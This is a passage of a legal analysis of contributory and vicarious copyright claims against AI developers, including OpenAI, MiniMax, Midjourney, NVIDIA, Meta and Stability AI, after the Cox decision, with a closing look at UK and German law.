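The publishers' direct claims against OpenAI and Microsoft are intact, and they were always the larger part of the case. The publishers say the companies copied their articles at five stages, which PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, lists as collecting the articles, training on them, "grounding" answers in pages fetched from the web, producing outputs, and a fifth stage hidden in the public version of the publishers' brief. The direct claims cover more than 10.8 million works, about six million of them from the Times. A claim over a few dozen short passages found in chat logs adds little to that.

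On 4 September 2026, all sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. OpenAI argues that training and Browse, the ChatGPT feature that reads web pages, are both fair use, and that the publishers implicitly allowed Browse to read their pages until they blocked it. The publishers were still waiting for a decision on 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

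For now the publishers are asking for judgment on outputs and grounding against Microsoft only. They say the court must first decide whether to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organisations made that accusation in July.

The abandoned contributory claim was a fallback, and its loss could still matter when the court rules on ChatGPT's outputs. If the court decides that the user makes the copy when ChatGPT repeats an article, the Times can no longer use that claim to hold OpenAI liable. Perplexity is arguing against CNN that the user makes the copy. OpenAI does not argue this in its September brief, but it may do so later.

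The Times had also alleged that Microsoft controlled and profited from OpenAI's infringement. This is a theory of vicarious liability, which neither *Cox* nor the reasoning of the August order affects. Microsoft has asked for judgment on every claim the Times and the Daily News group still have against it.

The publishers' September brief also lists chatbots that other people built on OpenAI's platform, including "Bypass Paywall" and "Remove Paywall", which look a little like evidence of encouragement. Under the old rule, leaving these up after a complaint would have been strong evidence against OpenAI. Under *Cox*, the publishers would have to show that OpenAI promoted the chatbots for bypassing paywalls, not merely tolerated them.

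### Where the 2025 reasoning still helps

After *Cox*, little of Stein's answer to the Betamax defence still holds in American copyright law. AEI, a Washington think tank, reads *Cox* as extending the Betamax protection to services that have a continuing relationship with their customers. That must be correct, because Cox billed its subscribers every month and still won. Stein argued that the Supreme Court had left room for other common-law rules. Justice Sotomayor made the same argument a year later, and seven Justices did not adopt it. Stein's comparison with *Kalem* still has some force, but it now fits a direct claim better. The Supreme Court's official summary of *Cox* cites *Kalem* as authority that mere knowledge is not enough.

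His reasoning on knowledge is still useful for claims under section 1202 of the Copyright Act, which forbids removing copyright notices, authors' names and similar information. A person breaks this rule by intentionally removing the information while knowing, or having reasonable grounds to know, that the removal will enable or conceal infringement. *Cox* does not change this standard, because Congress wrote it into the statute. A publisher can therefore still argue that OpenAI should have known what its users would do.

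In April 2025 Stein allowed such claims by the Daily News group and the Center for Investigative Reporting. The Daily News group had alleged that two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, stripped notices from web pages when OpenAI built a training dataset. Stein dismissed the Times's claim because its sample outputs were only excerpts, which could lack the notices even if the training data included them. He allowed Ziff Davis's claim in December.

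The difficulty for these publishers is proving that the removal was intentional. OpenAI says its software extracted readable text from the code of web pages, and that any lost notices were a side effect. It also argues that nothing was concealed. PPC Land reports that the parties' experts found 68 alleged reproductions in 108 million conversations, apparently across both sets of logs, and that OpenAI's expert concluded the user would have recognised the source in 63 of the 68.

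Evidence of knowledge can also increase what a direct infringer pays, because courts can award higher damages for wilful infringement. If the publishers defeat the fair use defence, the Times's warning and OpenAI's internal disagreements over copyright could matter again. In trademark law, "reason to know" is still enough for contributory liability under *Inwood*.

Courts outside the United States are not bound by *Cox*, and some have rules closer to the one the Times relied on. In *University of New South Wales v Moorhouse* (1975), the High Court of Australia held a university responsible for infringement on a photocopier in its library. One judge reasoned that a person who controls a means of copying, and has reason to suspect that people will probably use it to infringe, authorises the infringement unless they take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2012 the same court rejected film companies'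 claim against the internet provider iiNet, largely because iiNet could only stop the copying by cutting off its customers' connections. The developer of a hosted assistant can refuse a single request, so its position is closer to the university's. An Australian publisher would still have to show that real users had infringed, which could be difficult, judging by the chat logs in the OpenAI case.

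## Disney against MiniMax and Midjourney: claims built on advertising

The Times dropped its claim over ChatGPT's users because the claim relied on OpenAI's knowledge of infringement, which is not enough after *Cox*. The Hollywood studios suing MiniMax and Midjourney, whose models generate images and video, alleged from the start that the companies encouraged infringement. Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) notes that the studios object mainly to what the models produce for users, whereas most earlier plaintiffs objected to training. The companies' statements to users therefore matter more than they did in the newspaper cases.

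### "Just type what you want"

MiniMax, a Shanghai company founded in 2021, runs a generator called Hailuo AI. A subscriber types a description and gets back an image or a video of up to ten seconds. New users receive 500 free credits, enough for 20 six-second videos, and paid plans cost between $9.99 and $199.99 a month. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in a California federal court on 16 September 2025, in *Disney v. Minimax* (2025).

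The studios allege that very little prompting is needed to produce their characters. "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX" produced a video of Yoda, and "Minions" alone produced the yellow creatures from *Despicable Me*. The results often included costumes and backgrounds that the prompt had not mentioned.

MiniMax markets Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". According to the studios, MiniMax's YouTube channel promoted a video called "Superheroes will heal your soul" that featured Batman, Iron Man, Wonder Woman and many others. The company's accounts on Instagram, TikTok and WeChat showed clips of Spider-Man, the Joker, Shrek and Buzz Lightyear. One Instagram clip of the Minions received more than 18,600 likes.

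The most damaging example is an Instagram video from May 2025 labeled "paid partnership" with Hailuo. It tells viewers to open Hailuo and "just type what you want". The words "Spider-man and Supergirl kissing in the park" then appear in Hailuo's prompt box, followed by the finished clip and an invitation to download the app. MiniMax's website also has an Explore page, which displays videos made for other subscribers with the prompts that produced them.

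The studios also complain that MiniMax did not block prompts for their characters. Hailuo blocks prompts for violence or nudity but accepts prompts for Darth Vader. The studios wrote to MiniMax on 27 August 2025 with a long list of characters. They say they got no substantive answer and the service continued as before. They sued 20 days after the letter. That is a short time to build a copyright filter, but MiniMax could have taken down its own advertisements within a day.

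### The ruling of 22 May 2026

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. Nanonoble, the Singapore company that collects Hailuo's subscription payments, relied on the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox*. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney’s copyright claims*, Nanonoble also argued that US copyright law does not reach training that took place abroad. It added that the studios' evidence about outputs consisted mainly of 52 videos that their own lawyers had made, and that a copyright owner cannot infringe its own copyright.

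Perplexity makes the same objection to CNN's examples, but the studios have a better answer. The blog quotes Aaron Moss of Copyright Lately, who notes that the complaint also includes videos that subscribers posted on Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube. These are public copies made by people outside the lawsuit. The newspapers had great difficulty finding outsiders' copies in OpenAI's chat logs.

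Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. refused to dismiss any of the claims. He wrote that the studios "plausibly allege ... widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement", as MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) reports. According to Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax*, he thought the lawyers' sample videos made it plausible that Hailuo readily produces infringing images on request. He allowed the contributory claim because the defendants had used the studios' characters to advertise Hailuo's ability to reproduce them, which he treated as an affirmative step to induce infringement.

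Like Stein in the newspaper cases, Blumenfeld had to take the allegations as true. He therefore did not decide whether MiniMax had approved the Spider-Man video, whether anyone had made a similar one after watching it, or whether such a clip would infringe or be fair use. MiniMax can dispute all of this later, and other judges do not have to follow the ruling.

It does show that a claim based on advertising can survive *Cox*. The studios wrote their complaint six months before that decision, and parts of it are now out of date. For example, they alleged that MiniMax knew of infringement and failed to take simple steps against it, which was the Ninth Circuit's old test. But they also alleged that MiniMax encouraged infringement, so they did not have to ask permission to change their theory, whereas the Times had to do so for its claim against Microsoft.

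### Midjourney's motion

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which makes an image generator of the same name, in June 2025. *Framing the Future* (Yang, 2025) describes the suit as alleging both direct and secondary infringement. Warner Bros. filed its own suit in September, and Judge John Kronstadt approved combining the two cases in November, according to PacerMonitor's *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc*.

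According to the law firm Sterne Kessler's summary, the studios allege that a subscriber can get a picture of a famous character from a simple prompt that names no character, and that Midjourney shows many such pictures publicly to attract customers and persuade existing ones to pay for a higher tier. The studios also say that Midjourney ignored their letters and could have prevented at least some of the copying. Midjourney denies most of this and says that its copying is fair use. It also accuses the studios of "unclean hands", a defence against plaintiffs who have behaved badly, because the studios use Midjourney and train their own models on copyrighted material.

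In July 2026 Midjourney asked Kronstadt for judgment on the contributory claim, as OpenAI had done a month earlier. It argued that the claim fails after *Cox* because there is no evidence that Midjourney displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it, according to *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (Mealey's, 2026). Midjourney asked for judgment on the pleadings, though, so evidence is not really the issue at this stage.

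The studios replied in August that *Cox* does not protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. They also said that their complaints were "replete with allegations" of Midjourney's intent and that its motion did not address vicarious liability, as MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026) reports. The last point is their strongest, since *Cox* did not change the doctrine of vicarious liability and Midjourney would still face a trial over its users' copying even if it won the motion.

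Midjourney answered on 25 August that the studios were relying on conclusory allegations and on the conduct of third parties for whom it is not responsible. It argued that none of this was the "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement that the Supreme Court requires (MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026)). Its best argument is the one about third parties, which would be a good answer if most of the promotion turns out to be fans posting their own pictures, but not to pictures that Midjourney itself displayed to win customers, if the studios' description of those is accurate.

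Kronstadt does not seem to have ruled by early December 2026, and the parties are exchanging evidence about training. On 29 September a magistrate judge approved a plan for Midjourney to copy all the images and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026).

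### The *Grokster* evidence, item by item

The studios' allegations match the three kinds of evidence in *Grokster* unevenly.

| *Grokster* and StreamCast | MiniMax, as alleged | Midjourney, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Sought out former Napster users, with advertisements and internal plans to match | Advertised with the studios' characters, once with the prompt on screen | Displayed pictures of the characters to attract customers |
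| Developed no filters, and StreamCast turned down help with monitoring | Blocks violence and nudity but not famous characters | Moderates other content but did not curb copying |
| Earned more from advertising as use grew, and most use infringed | Sells credits and subscriptions; share of infringing use unknown | Sells tiered subscriptions; share of infringing use unknown |

MiniMax's advertisements are in one respect more explicit than the ones StreamCast prepared. The Spider-Man video showed viewers what to type, while readers of "#1 alternative to Napster" had to infer what the software was for. But the Supreme Court also had emails and unpublished drafts that revealed what the executives wanted, and the studios wrote their complaints before they could demand such documents.

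The allegations about filters are also stronger than in *Grokster*, because MiniMax already screens prompts on its own computers, while Grokster's users exchanged files that never passed through its servers. A jury could reasonably infer that MiniMax chose not to screen for copyrighted characters.

The third row is the weakest for the studios. They give no figure comparable to the statistician's estimate in *Grokster*, and subscribers to both services can make any number of original videos or pictures. A handful of popular clips does not establish the studios' theory that the characters attract subscribers, though it may be true. Evidence about filters and revenue is not enough without more direct evidence of intent, so the contributory claims depend on the first row.

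### What counts as an affirmative step

An AI developer can influence what people ask for in many ways besides the advertisements and instructions that the Court mentioned in *Grokster*, and courts have considered few of them.

A slogan promising a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" is unlikely to show inducement on its own, because most people it attracts presumably do not want to copy existing films. In *Grokster*, the Court saw no inducement in Sony's ads urging Betamax buyers to "record favorite shows" and "build a library", because neither use was necessarily infringing. The phrase "just type what you want" would have been equally harmless if the Instagram video had gone on to show someone requesting a sunset.

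Sony's argument is harder to make once an advertisement names a character. MiniMax could argue that a fan who makes a ten-second Spider-Man clip to amuse a friend is making fair use, so advertising that use does not promote infringement. No court has decided that, and the argument gets weaker when subscribers publish their clips to thousands of strangers. MiniMax's subscribers had also not been offered Spider-Man, unlike Betamax buyers, who were recording programmes that broadcasters had offered them for free.

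Showing what a model can produce is also different from telling people to produce it. A finished clip of Batman shows that the model can generate him, and viewers can infer that they could do the same. Putting the prompt on screen turns the clip into an instruction. Blumenfeld does not seem to have needed this distinction, because the studios had alleged both kinds of advertising, but it may matter against Midjourney if the studios can point only to finished pictures.

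A gallery is harder to classify. If employees choose the clips, putting Darth Vader on the front page is an editorial decision and looks like advertising. If software displays whatever subscribers made most recently, the page resembles a video-sharing site, and tolerating an infringing clip there is closer to the inaction that the Court excused in *Cox*. MiniMax's page shows prompts beside the clips, which makes encouragement more plausible because visitors can reuse the wording. A court would still want to know why the prompts are there, since displaying them is a sensible way to teach people to use any generator.

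A developer that suggests prompts goes further. If Hailuo's start page offered a button marked "Yoda with lightsaber", MiniMax could hardly claim that the idea came from the subscriber. Hailuo's Prompt Optimizer raises a related problem because, by default, it rewrites a subscriber's prompt before the model receives it. The studios mention the feature to show that MiniMax has control over prompts. It would matter much more if the logs showed that Prompt Optimizer turned requests for "a superhero" into requests for Superman, because the infringing request would then be MiniMax's own.

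Some social media posts are easier to attribute to MiniMax than others. Its official account appears as joint author of most of the Instagram clips in the complaint, so it can't easily disown them. But the account that published the paid Spider-Man video had posted another Spider-Man clip a month earlier, also urging people to download Hailuo, and the studios attribute that one only to a subscriber. If MiniMax paid for both, both are its advertisements, but if it paid for only the later one, the earlier clip shows what a customer liked about Hailuo and is weak evidence of MiniMax's purpose.

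A marketing manager who publishes a clip of the Joker as part of the job is acting for the company. An engineer who posts one at home on a personal account probably isn't, but the post could still help show what people inside the company thought the product was for, as internal messages did in *Grokster*.

Under *Grokster* and *Cox*, a developer does not induce infringement merely by leaving out a filter, however easy the filter would be to build. That result is uncomfortable because filters seem to work. In October 2026 VN.ai, a startup that checks AI output for copyright problems, published a test of 15 generators. Seedance 2.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had improved markedly after studios sent formal demands, according to Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий* (2026), a Russian report on the test. Under *Cox*,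 ignoring such a demand does not make a developer an inducer.

VN.ai also found that all 15 models produced a protected character at least once when the prompt had not named it, though the company has a commercial interest in finding such outputs and "at least once" is a low threshold. These outputs are poor evidence of inducement, even if they sound worse for the developer than a model that draws Spider-Man only on request. A user who asks for a man in a cape and gets Superman was not encouraged to copy the character and barely took part in the copying. Such outputs are far more useful to a studio that claims the developer made the copy itself.

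### *Andersen v. Stability AI*

In one earlier ruling, a court came close to treating a model's design as inducement. A group of artists led by the cartoonist Sarah Andersen had sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, along with Midjourney and others. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick, also in California, allowed them to add a claim of induced infringement against Stability, as The Verge Today's *Stability midjourney artist lawsuit copyright trademark claims approved* reports.

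The artists argued that Stable Diffusion contains their works in compressed form, so that people who run it inevitably make copies. They quoted Stability's chief executive as saying that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. Orrick thought it plausible that Stability had built the model to facilitate infringement.

That reasoning fits badly with *Cox*. A design that makes infringement possible, or even frequent, now counts toward liability only if the product has no substantial lawful use, and people use Stable Diffusion to make many kinds of original pictures. This is the tailoring route, which authors are trying against the chipmaker NVIDIA. The artists' best remaining argument is probably the chief executive's remark, because it was a public statement about what the product could do. But he was describing how much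 the file held, not urging anyone to extract a particular artist's picture. MiniMax's video is much better evidence of encouragement. Orrick does not seem to have reconsidered the inducement claim since *Cox*.

### One clip, two claims

The studios mainly claim that MiniMax infringes directly. They compare Hailuo to a "virtual vending machine" that hands out copies of their characters. They plead secondary liability only as an alternative, in case MiniMax argues that its subscribers' volitional conduct, not its own, makes the copies. The Times pleaded its contributory claim in the same way.

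The advertisements support both claims. MiniMax itself displayed the Joker to the public when it posted a clip of him on its Instagram page, and it can't shift responsibility for that decision to a subscriber's prompt. The studios can sue over the clip as a copy and also offer it as evidence that MiniMax encouraged subscribers to make more. They can use the Explore page similarly, though MiniMax could reply that subscribers supplied the prompts and software did the rest.

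If Blumenfeld or a jury decides that MiniMax makes the copies, neither will need to decide whether it also induced users to make them. The studios would gain little by proving both, because they can collect statutory damages only once for each work, however many times MiniMax infringed it. A finding that the clips are fair use would end the inducement claim too.

The claim could also fail at an earlier step if the studios can't identify an actual infringer. The music publishers' secondary claims against Anthropic failed at first for that reason, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). The studios have collected subscribers' posts, which should protect them from this problem, at least for the characters who appear in the posts.

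The studios could also avoid having to prove intent by claiming vicarious liability. MiniMax's filters for violence and nudity are good evidence that it can control what Hailuo produces, and unlike Cox, it sells credits that subscribers spend on each clip. MiniMax will presumably answer, as Perplexity does, that a lawful clip costs the same number of credits as an infringing one. The studios would then have to prove that people subscribe partly for the characters. The advertisements would help them prove this too, since MiniMax presumably chose clips it expected to attract customers.

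MiniMax therefore has reason to be careful with the volition argument. Perplexity takes less risk in arguing that its users make the copies, because CNN has little evidence that Perplexity encouraged them. If MiniMax wins the same point, the studios will turn to their alternative claim of secondary liability and show the jury the video of Spider-Man and Supergirl as evidence that MiniMax encouraged copying.

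## Nazemian v. NVIDIA: a tool said to have one unlawful use

Under *Cox*, a plaintiff can prove intent by showing that a company encouraged infringement, as the studios suing MiniMax try to do with its advertisements, or that its service is tailored to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial lawful use. In a suit against the chipmaker NVIDIA, a group of authors making the second argument persuaded a California judge to look at one small part of a product instead of the whole. The argument would probably fail if it had to cover the whole of a product that does many things.

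These authors accuse NVIDIA's business customers, not chatbot users, of copying. The customers allegedly used NVIDIA's software to download pirated books and train their own language models.

### The scripts

NVIDIA sells the chips many companies use to train AI models. It also trains its own models and supplies a toolkit, the NeMo Megatron Framework, that customers use to build theirs. Abdi Nazemian and other authors sued in early 2024, after NVIDIA said publicly that it trained models on The Pile, a large collection of text. One part of The Pile, Books3, holds about 196,000 books from a pirate site. TorrentFreak's *NVIDIA Denies Copyright Infringement Claims in Authors' AI Lawsuit* (2024) reports that NVIDIA admitted training on The Pile but denied making multiple copies of Books3.

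At first the suit concerned only NVIDIA's own copying. In October 2025 the plaintiffs asked to add secondary claims, relying on documents NVIDIA had handed over a few weeks earlier. Their *Notice of Motion and Motion to Modify Scheduling Order* (2025) also quotes NVIDIA's website, where the company wrote that it "provides utilities to download and prepare the Pile dataset". Judge Jon Tigar allowed the new claims in January 2026, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bad news for NVIDIA* (2026).

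The utilities were scripts, small programs that automate a task. According to the plaintiffs, NVIDIA worried that customers would find The Pile slow to download, so it wrote code that fetched and unpacked 30 of the dataset's files in about 70 minutes.

Nine days after *Cox*, NVIDIA (2026) asked Tigar to judge the toolkit as a whole. Customers can use it to train models on licensed or out-of-copyright text, build speech recognition systems or analyse biological molecules. NVIDIA said that the download option was off by default, and that a customer who changed the script to turn it on could use the same code with any dataset. It also pointed out that the plaintiffs had not alleged that any customer downloaded The Pile this way.

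The authors replied that they were challenging the scripts, not the toolkit. In *Plaintiffs' Supplemental Brief Regarding Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), their lawyers argued that nobody could run the scripts without copying the books. They said *Cox* would have been different if Cox had given its subscribers software that automatically downloaded pirated films. NVIDIA had compared its toolkit to Microsoft Word, which opens any document, copyrighted or not. The lawyers said a better comparison would be a version of Word with a function that fetched pirated text and put it into the document.

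### The ruling of 5 May 2026

Tigar let the contributory claim proceed on both of the grounds that *Cox* allows. He judged the scripts rather than the toolkit, and wrote that on the authors' account they existed only to "speed up the process of infringement". He contrasted them with Sony's video recorders and Cox's internet service. Tigar was only assuming that the allegations were true, though TorrentFreak's *NVIDIA's Shadow Library Scripts 'Have No Other Purpose' Than Infringement, Judge Rules* (2026) treats his description of the scripts as a finding. Frankfurt Kurnit note that the authors still have to prove what NVIDIA meant the scripts to do.

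NVIDIA argued that the plaintiffs needed evidence of promotion or marketing to show inducement. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) reports that Tigar disagreed, holding that advertising is only one example of encouragement and that writing and distributing code to download copyrighted files can be another. This could save the claim if a higher court decides that the toolkit is what should be judged, because lawful uses do not protect a company that induces infringement.

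It is also the more doubtful half of the ruling. If supplying a tool counts as encouraging its unlawful use, a company could be liable for inducement even if the tool had plenty of lawful uses and the company never urged anyone to misuse it, which *Sony* was meant to prevent. The plaintiffs' better evidence is NVIDIA's alleged worry about download times, because it suggests that NVIDIA wanted customers to have this particular dataset.

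The vicarious claim failed, although Tigar gave the authors 21 days to amend it. They had shown that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, but not that it could stop customers from obtaining or using the pirated books. They also had not shown that access to The Pile attracted customers to NVIDIA.

A trial is still far away. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the parties until 12 February 2027 to finish gathering evidence, and in August they were still arguing about that deadline. The authors will presumably need to find a customer who ran the scripts, which should be easier than finding infringing ChatGPT users among millions of anonymous conversations. But such a customer could argue that downloading the books to train a model was fair use. If a court agreed, there would be no infringement for which NVIDIA could be liable, and the scripts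 would have a lawful use.

### Which thing is the service?

Justice Thomas's rule in *Cox* depends on whether "the provided service" is tailored to infringement, but it does not explain how to decide what the service is when a company supplies many things together. Cox sold internet access, and nobody suggested dividing that service into parts.

NVIDIA argues that courts should judge the whole product because almost any general-purpose software would otherwise be at risk, including cloud platforms and compilers (programs that turn source code into something a computer can run). A plaintiff allowed to pick out one part can usually find one that looks bad on its own. Perfect 10 could have said that each of Google's links to a stolen photograph was a separate service whose only use was to lead people to that photograph. The record labels could have said the same of Cox's connection to a house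 where someone did nothing online but pirate music. Both arguments would make the lawful uses of a search engine or an internet connection irrelevant, even though those uses are why *Sony* protects sellers.

The argument for judging the part separately from the whole is that a company could otherwise avoid liability for any unlawful tool by bundling it with lawful ones. If NVIDIA had sold a program that only downloaded Books3, few people would call it a general-purpose product. It is hard to see why adding that program to a speech recognition toolkit should change the answer.

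Courts have already dealt with this problem in patent law, from which the Supreme Court borrowed the tailoring rule. In *Lucent v. Gateway* (2009), the owner of a patent on a method of entering information sued over the calendar that people used to pick dates in Microsoft Outlook. Microsoft answered that Outlook had many lawful uses. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, held that the jury could judge the date-picker alone, because putting it inside a larger program did not change what it did. Neither side cited *Lucent* in its brief on *Cox*, but it supports Tigar's approach.

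It does not settle how small a part can be. NVIDIA says the scripts contain a general downloader that works with any dataset, and the only objection is that one option leads to The Pile. The authors say NVIDIA built the scripts for The Pile and they do nothing else. A court could sensibly choose between these descriptions by remembering that the tailoring rule lets it infer intent from a product that is good for nothing but infringement. That inference is reasonable for a component that engineers wrote for one job and could have left out without affecting the rest. It is much weaker for a single setting, and weaker still for one thing that some customers do with a general feature.

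### From a script to an assistant

If a publisher has to judge a general assistant as a whole, the assistant is not tailored to infringement on either approach. That leaves open whether a publisher can instead single out something narrower, as the authors did.

The relevant tool might be a single feature of an assistant. A feature that lets the assistant read web pages has obvious lawful uses, even if it sometimes reads pages it shouldn't. But if a developer added a button that searched pirate sites for a copy of whatever book the user named, that would be close to the NVIDIA scripts, and the assistant's other uses, such as writing cover letters, would be a poor defence.

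A publisher would have more trouble arguing that the part of a model that stores a memorised novel has no use except reproducing that novel. No engineer wrote that part, and usually nobody can separate it from the rest of the model or give it to a customer. The publisher would do better to argue that the developer itself made the copy.

Fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on a smaller set of material, can produce a narrower tool. A developer might fine-tune an image generator on one studio's cartoons and sell the result as a separate product. The studio could reasonably ask a court to judge that product on its own. The studio might still lose, because people could use the fine-tuned version to draw new characters in a similar style, and copyright does not protect a style. A version that did little except redraw the studio's own characters would be much harder to defend. If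 a customer did the fine-tuning through a developer's service that accepts any lawful data, the developer could argue that its service was general and only the customer's version was narrow.

Applications that other people build on a model, such as the "Bypass Paywall" chatbot on OpenAI's platform, raise the same issue. The chatbot's maker may well have tailored it to infringement. But OpenAI supplied the model, which is useful for almost everything, so a publisher would have to argue that hosting this one chatbot was a separate service. That seems a stretch because NVIDIA allegedly wrote its scripts, whereas someone else designed this chatbot, so its narrow purpose is evidence of that person's intent rather than OpenAI's.

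### Meta and the other downloaders

Authors and film companies have also brought secondary liability claims over how Meta collected training data. They allege that Meta used BitTorrent, a system in which people download pieces of a file from one another while uploading pieces to others. Someone who uploads more gets faster downloads.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the authors suing Meta say that it sent parts of pirated books to strangers while downloading them. On 25 March 2026, hours after the Supreme Court decided *Cox*, Judge Vince Chhabria let them add a claim that Meta had contributed to those strangers' infringement. Ritti and Whitford (2026), in *Cox ruling in US clouds contributory infringement claims against AI companies*, report that he thought the authors should have brought the claim earlier and that he called their lawyers' excuses "a bunch of doubletalk". His order did not decide whether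 the contributory claim was sound, and it did not decide any vicarious claim.

The alleged direct infringers here are people who downloaded the books from Meta, regardless of what they did with them. *Cox* makes the claim difficult because Meta apparently wanted the books for itself and can argue that BitTorrent uploads automatically and has many lawful uses. The plaintiffs would do better to describe the service as the supply of particular pirated books, which has no such range of uses. But supplying the books would be a reason to hold Meta directly liable for distributing them, which the plaintiffs already claim.

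On the day of the *Cox* decision, Meta also drew Chhabria's attention to it in a separate torrenting case brought by Entrepreneur Media.

Judge Eumi Lee went further in June, in a suit by Strike 3 Holdings and Counterlife Media, which own adult films. The companies say Meta used BitTorrent to copy at least 2,396 of their films between 2018 and 2025 to train its models. Meta suggested that employees or visitors might have downloaded films for their own entertainment. Lee found this hard to believe on the facts alleged. For example, computers linked to Meta had fetched different files with "dragon" in the title on the same day, and eight episodes of *Ted Lasso* out of order, which looked more like an algorithm than a person choosing something to watch.

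The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026), dated 11 June, let the direct, vicarious and contributory claims all proceed. In both secondary claims, the alleged direct infringers are Meta's employees, not the people who received files from it. Lee accepted that merely giving employees servers and internet access would not be enough after *Cox*. She held that the film companies had adequately alleged inducement because Meta had set up an algorithm and private cloud servers, which she called "tools tailored to infringe copyrighted works using BitTorrent". Despite that phrase, she did not decide the separate tailoring ground or ask whether the servers had other uses, which they presumably did. The inducement claim adds little to the direct one, since a company that orders its employees to copy films has more or less copied them itself.

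The vicarious liability dispute before Lee was mainly about financial interest, since an employer can control what its employees do at work. Lee reasoned that models improve with more and better training data and that better models attract users, much as a larger music library attracted people to Napster. Tigar had found no such attraction in NVIDIA's case, but there the customers were allegedly copying books for their own models, not NVIDIA's. Lee's reasoning would cover infringement that improves the developer's model, but it would not help a newspaper whose articles a user copies out of a chatbot.

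## Getty Images v. Stability AI and GEMA v. OpenAI: Britain and Germany

European courts, which *Cox* does not bind, have also begun to rule on AI developers, and they have asked little about what the developers knew of their users. The main issue in London was whether a trained model is itself a copy of the photographs in its training data. A central issue in Munich, and in a case now before the EU's highest court, is who makes the copy when a chatbot answers a question.

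### Secondary infringement in Britain

In Britain, "secondary infringement" does not usually mean helping someone else to infringe. It covers people who deal in infringing copies after someone has made them, which the London law firm Slaughter and May calls "downstream dealings". Section 22 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 forbids importing an infringing copy into the UK except for private use. Section 23 forbids selling or distributing one, or possessing one in the course of business. The typical defendant is a trader with a van full of pirated DVDs. (The Act puts a few other people under the same heading, such as someone who lends a hall for an infringing performance.)

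The trader is liable only if he knew, or had reason to believe, that the DVDs were infringing copies. That resembles the "reason to know" that was enough in New York until *Cox*, but a British court asks what the trader knew about the goods, not about his customers' copying, as the American courts did. His liability doesn't depend on what customers do with the DVDs.

In Britain, people who help others to copy usually face a different claim, that they authorised the infringement. In *CBS Songs v. Amstrad* (1988), record companies objected to a tape recorder with two decks that could copy a cassette at double speed. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that Amstrad had given its customers the means to copy but had not claimed to give them permission. Amstrad won, as Sony had in the Betamax case four years earlier.

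### Is a model an infringing copy?

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in January 2023 for training Stable Diffusion on its pictures. By the time Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment in the High Court on 4 November 2025, Getty had dropped most of its case. According to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*, it dropped its claim about training because it could not connect the training with the UK, and its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them. The main remaining copyright claim was that Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy, which Stability had imported and distributed.

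Getty could argue this because UK law treats an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. This stops pirates from getting around the law by pressing DVDs abroad. Getty applied the rule to the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its outputs. It argued that Stability would have infringed Getty's copyright if it had made the weights in the UK (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

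Smith first had to decide whether weights can be an "article", since the word suggests a physical object. She held that an article can be intangible. That seems right, because otherwise a dealer in pirated films could avoid the Act by sending files instead of discs.

The claim failed because Smith held that the weights were not an "infringing copy". Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025) explains that Stability's training had exposed the weights to infringing copies and altered them as a result, but that they had never stored the visual information in the photographs, only patterns and features learned from them. In Smith's view, an article that has never contained a copy cannot be an infringing copy.

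Getty's reading is plausible, because under the Act the test is whether the *making* of the article would have infringed, and making the weights involved copying photographs. But it would have strange results. Suppose a student illegally photocopies a textbook, studies it and writes her own notes. Making the notes involved an infringement, but few people would call the notes an infringing copy of the textbook unless they contained whole pages of it.

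For that reason the judgment may not protect every model. Smith ruled on the evidence about Stable Diffusion, so a claimant who could prove that another model had memorised particular works could still argue that it was an infringing copy. The company would also have to know or have reason to believe that it was one, and a letter with examples attached would presumably be enough.

A claim of that kind would work best against companies that release their models for download, because people in Britain then receive the article itself. A company that keeps its model on foreign servers and sends only answers to British users arguably imports nothing. In the United States, companies that host their models have tended to be more exposed to secondary liability.

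Getty did win part of its trade mark claim, over generated images that carried versions of its watermarks. Stability had argued that users were responsible. Getty said after the judgment that Smith had rejected this argument and placed responsibility on the company that controls the training images.

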